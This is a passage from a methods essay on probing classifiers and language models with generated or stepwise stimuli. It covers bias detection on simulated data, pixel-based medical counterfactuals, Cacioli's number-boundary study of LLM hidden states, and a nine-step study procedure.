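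Ma and colleagues tested their method for detecting racial bias on simulated data in which the inputs depended on a protected attribute but the correct labels did not. They trained 1,000 classifiers of ten types on these data. Because they knew how the data were generated, they could calculate how often each classifier's prediction stayed the same when the attribute changed. They counted a classifier as biased if this happened in fewer than 80% of cases.

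The method flagged 96.1% of the biased classifiers and 22.0% of those counted as fair. If 20 of 100 classifiers were biased, it would correctly flag about 19 and wrongly flag about 18, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. Some of those false alarms are less serious than they sound, because a classifier counts as fair even if its predictions change in up to 20% of cases.

This test checks the statistics but not the X-ray generator, because the simulated data were lists of numbers rather than images. Ma and colleagues report similar detection rates on X-rays, with about 15% false alarms. But for the X-rays they estimated the true bias using representations from the same generator, so a flaw in the generator could affect both the test and the estimate used to judge it.

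Planted tests can also be too easy. A method may recover a rule based on ear length but fail on a network that combines hundreds of features. The planted rules should include a few difficult ones, such as a rule that responds to two features only in combination.

### Confirmation on real images

Testing on real images can show that a result holds only for generated ones, as it did in Xu's audit of image-preference scorers. The test should check a prediction made beforehand, such as that the network will mistake more ducks for rabbits than rabbits for ducks.

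Such mistakes may be too rare to analyze. If 60% of a network's duck–rabbit confusions go in the predicted direction, a test needs about 200 confusions to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference from an even split. If the network confuses the two animals in 1% of photographs, getting 200 confusions takes 20,000 photographs. ImageNet's validation set has 250, with 50 for each of the two duck and three rabbit labels. A realistic test would need to collect difficult photographs, such as those of distant or partly hidden animals.

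Comparing many networks is easier. Khan and colleagues tested their 17 networks on both CIFAR-10 photographs and generated pictures of the same ten classes. The two sets of accuracies have a rank correlation of about 0.95, so the generated pictures put the networks in nearly the same order as the photographs did, but they did not preserve the gaps between networks. ViT-Base beat DenseNet-121 by 0.9 percentage points on photographs and by 6.4 on generated pictures. Accuracy is also a poor guide to where a boundary lies, since most of these pictures are probably far from one.

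*Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) reports that, for three melanoma classifiers, differences in sensitivity by sex, age and skin type followed similar trends on real and generated images. This supports using generated images to compare how those classifiers perform across patient groups, but the trends could also be similar because the generator learned the correlations in the real collection.

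Real and generated results can agree too well. Raj and colleagues compared five models on real and generated pictures of people cooking or programming, which gave 100 pairs of selection rates. In 76 of the pairs, the rates differ by no more than 0.01 percentage points. Many of the rates come in steps of about two points, which suggests samples of around 50. Independent samples of that size would usually differ by several points even if a model treated both sets alike. The largest mismatch for GPT-5.2, 3.75% against 43.75%, looks like a missing digit.

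The models may have based their answers on the identity names in the options, or the two sets of results may not be fully independent, so the match is poor evidence that the generated pictures were faithful.

### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, try to avoid the problem by doing without a generative model. Their method starts with a scan that a classifier calls healthy and changes it until the classifier calls it diseased. It works as follows:

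1. For every scan in a reference set that the classifier calls diseased, a tool called ReX covers different parts with a fixed value, usually zero. It uses the classifier's answers to find a small set of pixels that is enough for "diseased".
2. The method picks the diseased scan closest to the healthy one, pixel by pixel. This scan is the donor.
3. It takes the pixel values from the donor's small set and sorts them, discarding duplicates.
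4. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the centre of the area that mattered in the donor.
5. It moves each pixel in the rectangle toward the nearest donor value and asks the classifier again. If the label hasn't changed, it takes larger steps and then tries larger rectangles, up to a limit on the total change.
6. Once the label changes, it smooths the rectangle's edges.

A stricter version uses pixels that are both sufficient and necessary, meaning that covering them would also change the donor's label.

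Kelly and colleagues tested their method on 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labeled negative. They compared it with a generative adversarial network method (GANterfactual), a diffusion method (MoPaDi), and pasting the donor's important pixels into the healthy image. A result counted as a success if it changed the label and stayed within a chosen distance of the original.

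The stricter version succeeded on 85% of the MRI images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images within 0.48. It did better than the alternatives at short distances. GANterfactual changed the label of most MRI images, but none of its results fell within the largest pixel-distance limit. Its results also looked much more alike than the originals did. On skin images, both generative methods and one form of pasting had higher success rates when larger changes were allowed.

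These results show that the method makes smaller changes. Kelly and colleagues also claim that it eliminates "generator-induced confounding effects", which is true only if "generator" means a trained model. The method is still a procedure for producing altered pictures, and each part of it involves a choice that can affect the result:

- **The covering value.** Zero is black, which is normal around a brain scan but strange in the middle of a photograph of skin. The pixels that ReX finds important may depend on this choice. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) looks for medically meaningful reference images for a related family of methods, but it produces them with generative models, which brings the original problem back.
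- **The donor.** Pixel distance depends on brightness and framing as well as anatomy. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a reference set with little variety limits the changes available.
- **The pasted values.** Sorting the donor's pixel values discards their arrangement. The rectangle may take on the brightness of a tumour without its shape or texture, and its edges may be enough to change the label.
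- **The smoothing.** In the published algorithm, smoothing comes after the last query to the classifier, and no step checks that the label is still "diseased".

None of the baselines used a healthy scan as the donor. If moving pixels toward another healthy scan's values changed the label just as easily, the classifier would be responding to the rectangle rather than to signs of disease. The small distances don't rule this out, since many nearby boundary crossings have no meaning to people.

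The method has an advantage over a trained generator because it gives the same result every time, and an experimenter can change the covering value, donor or rectangle separately to see whether the conclusion still holds. Moving gradually toward the donor values also produces a continuum, and anyone can inspect the point where the network's decision changes.

### A continuum of numbers

Whole numbers form a continuum that needs no image generator. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, used them to test whether six small language models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families separate one-digit from two-digit numbers more than the size of the numbers would predict. The stimuli were the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed".

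For each number, Cacioli averaged a model's internal activity over four sentences, then measured the distance between every pair of numbers. Two formulas competed to explain the distances:

d = |log x − log y|

d = |log x − log y| + 1 if x and y lie on opposite sides of 10, and |log x − log y| otherwise.

The first formula gives a distance of 0.12 between 8 and 9 and 0.11 between 9 and 10. The second raises the distance between 9 and 10 to 1.11. The second formula fitted better in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis, and raised the average rank correlation with the measured distances by 0.02 to 0.09. For a boundary at 100, the correlation rose by 0.16 to 0.48. Placing the boundary at 15 made the fit worse, and placing it at 150 improved it by no more than 0.04.

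The models' answers were much less consistent than their internal activity. When asked to choose between descriptions such as "one digit" and "two digits", Gemma switched at 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12. The others showed no usable boundary. The study therefore gives strong evidence of a break in the internal activity, but it found a decision boundary near 10 in only two models.

The break may come from the stimuli. Language models receive text in pieces called tokens, so the stimulus at step a is

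x(a) = tokenise(write(a)).

The value rises by one at every step, but the written number gets longer between 9 and 10. In Gemma and Qwen, "9" is one token and "10" is two. In Mistral and Phi, the token count rises from two to three. The model's input therefore jumps at this step even though the values are evenly spaced, much as a diffusion model's images can switch suddenly from a mountain to a lion.

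Llama represents both "9" and "10" as single tokens and still showed the effect at 10, so the effect doesn't require an increase in the number of tokens. But the number of digits still changes there, and the tokens for one-digit and two-digit numbers may occur in different contexts in the training text. Cacioli concludes that the input format is enough to produce the break, even if the model hasn't learned the category. The format is therefore a confound in experiments on how a model categorises quantities.

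Cacioli tried to separate format from meaning with temperatures, which pass from cold to hot at about 22 °C without a change in format. The models showed no extra separation at that point. This control isn't entirely clean, because the series, from −20 to 100, included a minus sign and a change to three digits. Made-up words in a stated order, such as "glorp" and "blicket", produced only a very small effect at the corresponding position.

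A simpler control would keep the values and change the format. Writing the numbers as "08", "09", "10" and "11" gives them all two digits, and spelling them out as "eight", "nine", "ten" and "eleven" removes the digits. If the break at 10 disappeared in both cases, the format would be the cause. The experimenter would also need to list the tokens at every step, since a tokeniser can introduce new breaks in either version.

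### A procedure for a new study

The order of the checks matters because failing some of them can end a study before anyone tests a network. Also, an experimenter who has already seen the results may adjust the stimuli to fit them.

1. **Write down the claim and what would refute it.** "Network A switches to 'rabbit' before network B on the same pictures" is easier to defend than "network A is biased toward 'rabbit'". Include a prediction about real photographs.
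2. **Choose generators that differ in kind.** Use at least two, including a rendering program if possible. Six are needed before agreement on the order of two networks becomes unlikely to be chance alone.
3. **Inspect the stimuli.** Make null edits and round trips, and list the tokens if the stimuli are text. Ask people who don't know the hypothesis what they see at each step, and keep a record of every picture removed.
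4. **Run planted rules.** Include one that should give a known PSE and one that sees only the background. If the background rule gives a rising curve, fix the generator or drop it.
5. **Sweep, then bisect.** For each network and seed, run a coarse sweep and bisect every change it finds, recording the top label throughout.
6. **Compare networks within each generator.** Report the PSE for every combination of network and generator, with intervals that include variation between seeds. If the order reverses, report the reversal and look for the feature behind it.
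7. **Break the suspected link.** If fur seems to explain an early switch, make a series in which the outline changes but the fur does not. For a vision-language model, also change the wording of the answers and try a blank picture.
8. **Test the prediction on real photographs.** Choose difficult ones, and calculate beforehand how many errors the comparison needs.
9. **Publish the pictures around each crossing**, along with the seeds, prompts and settings, so that other people can judge what changed when the network's answer did.
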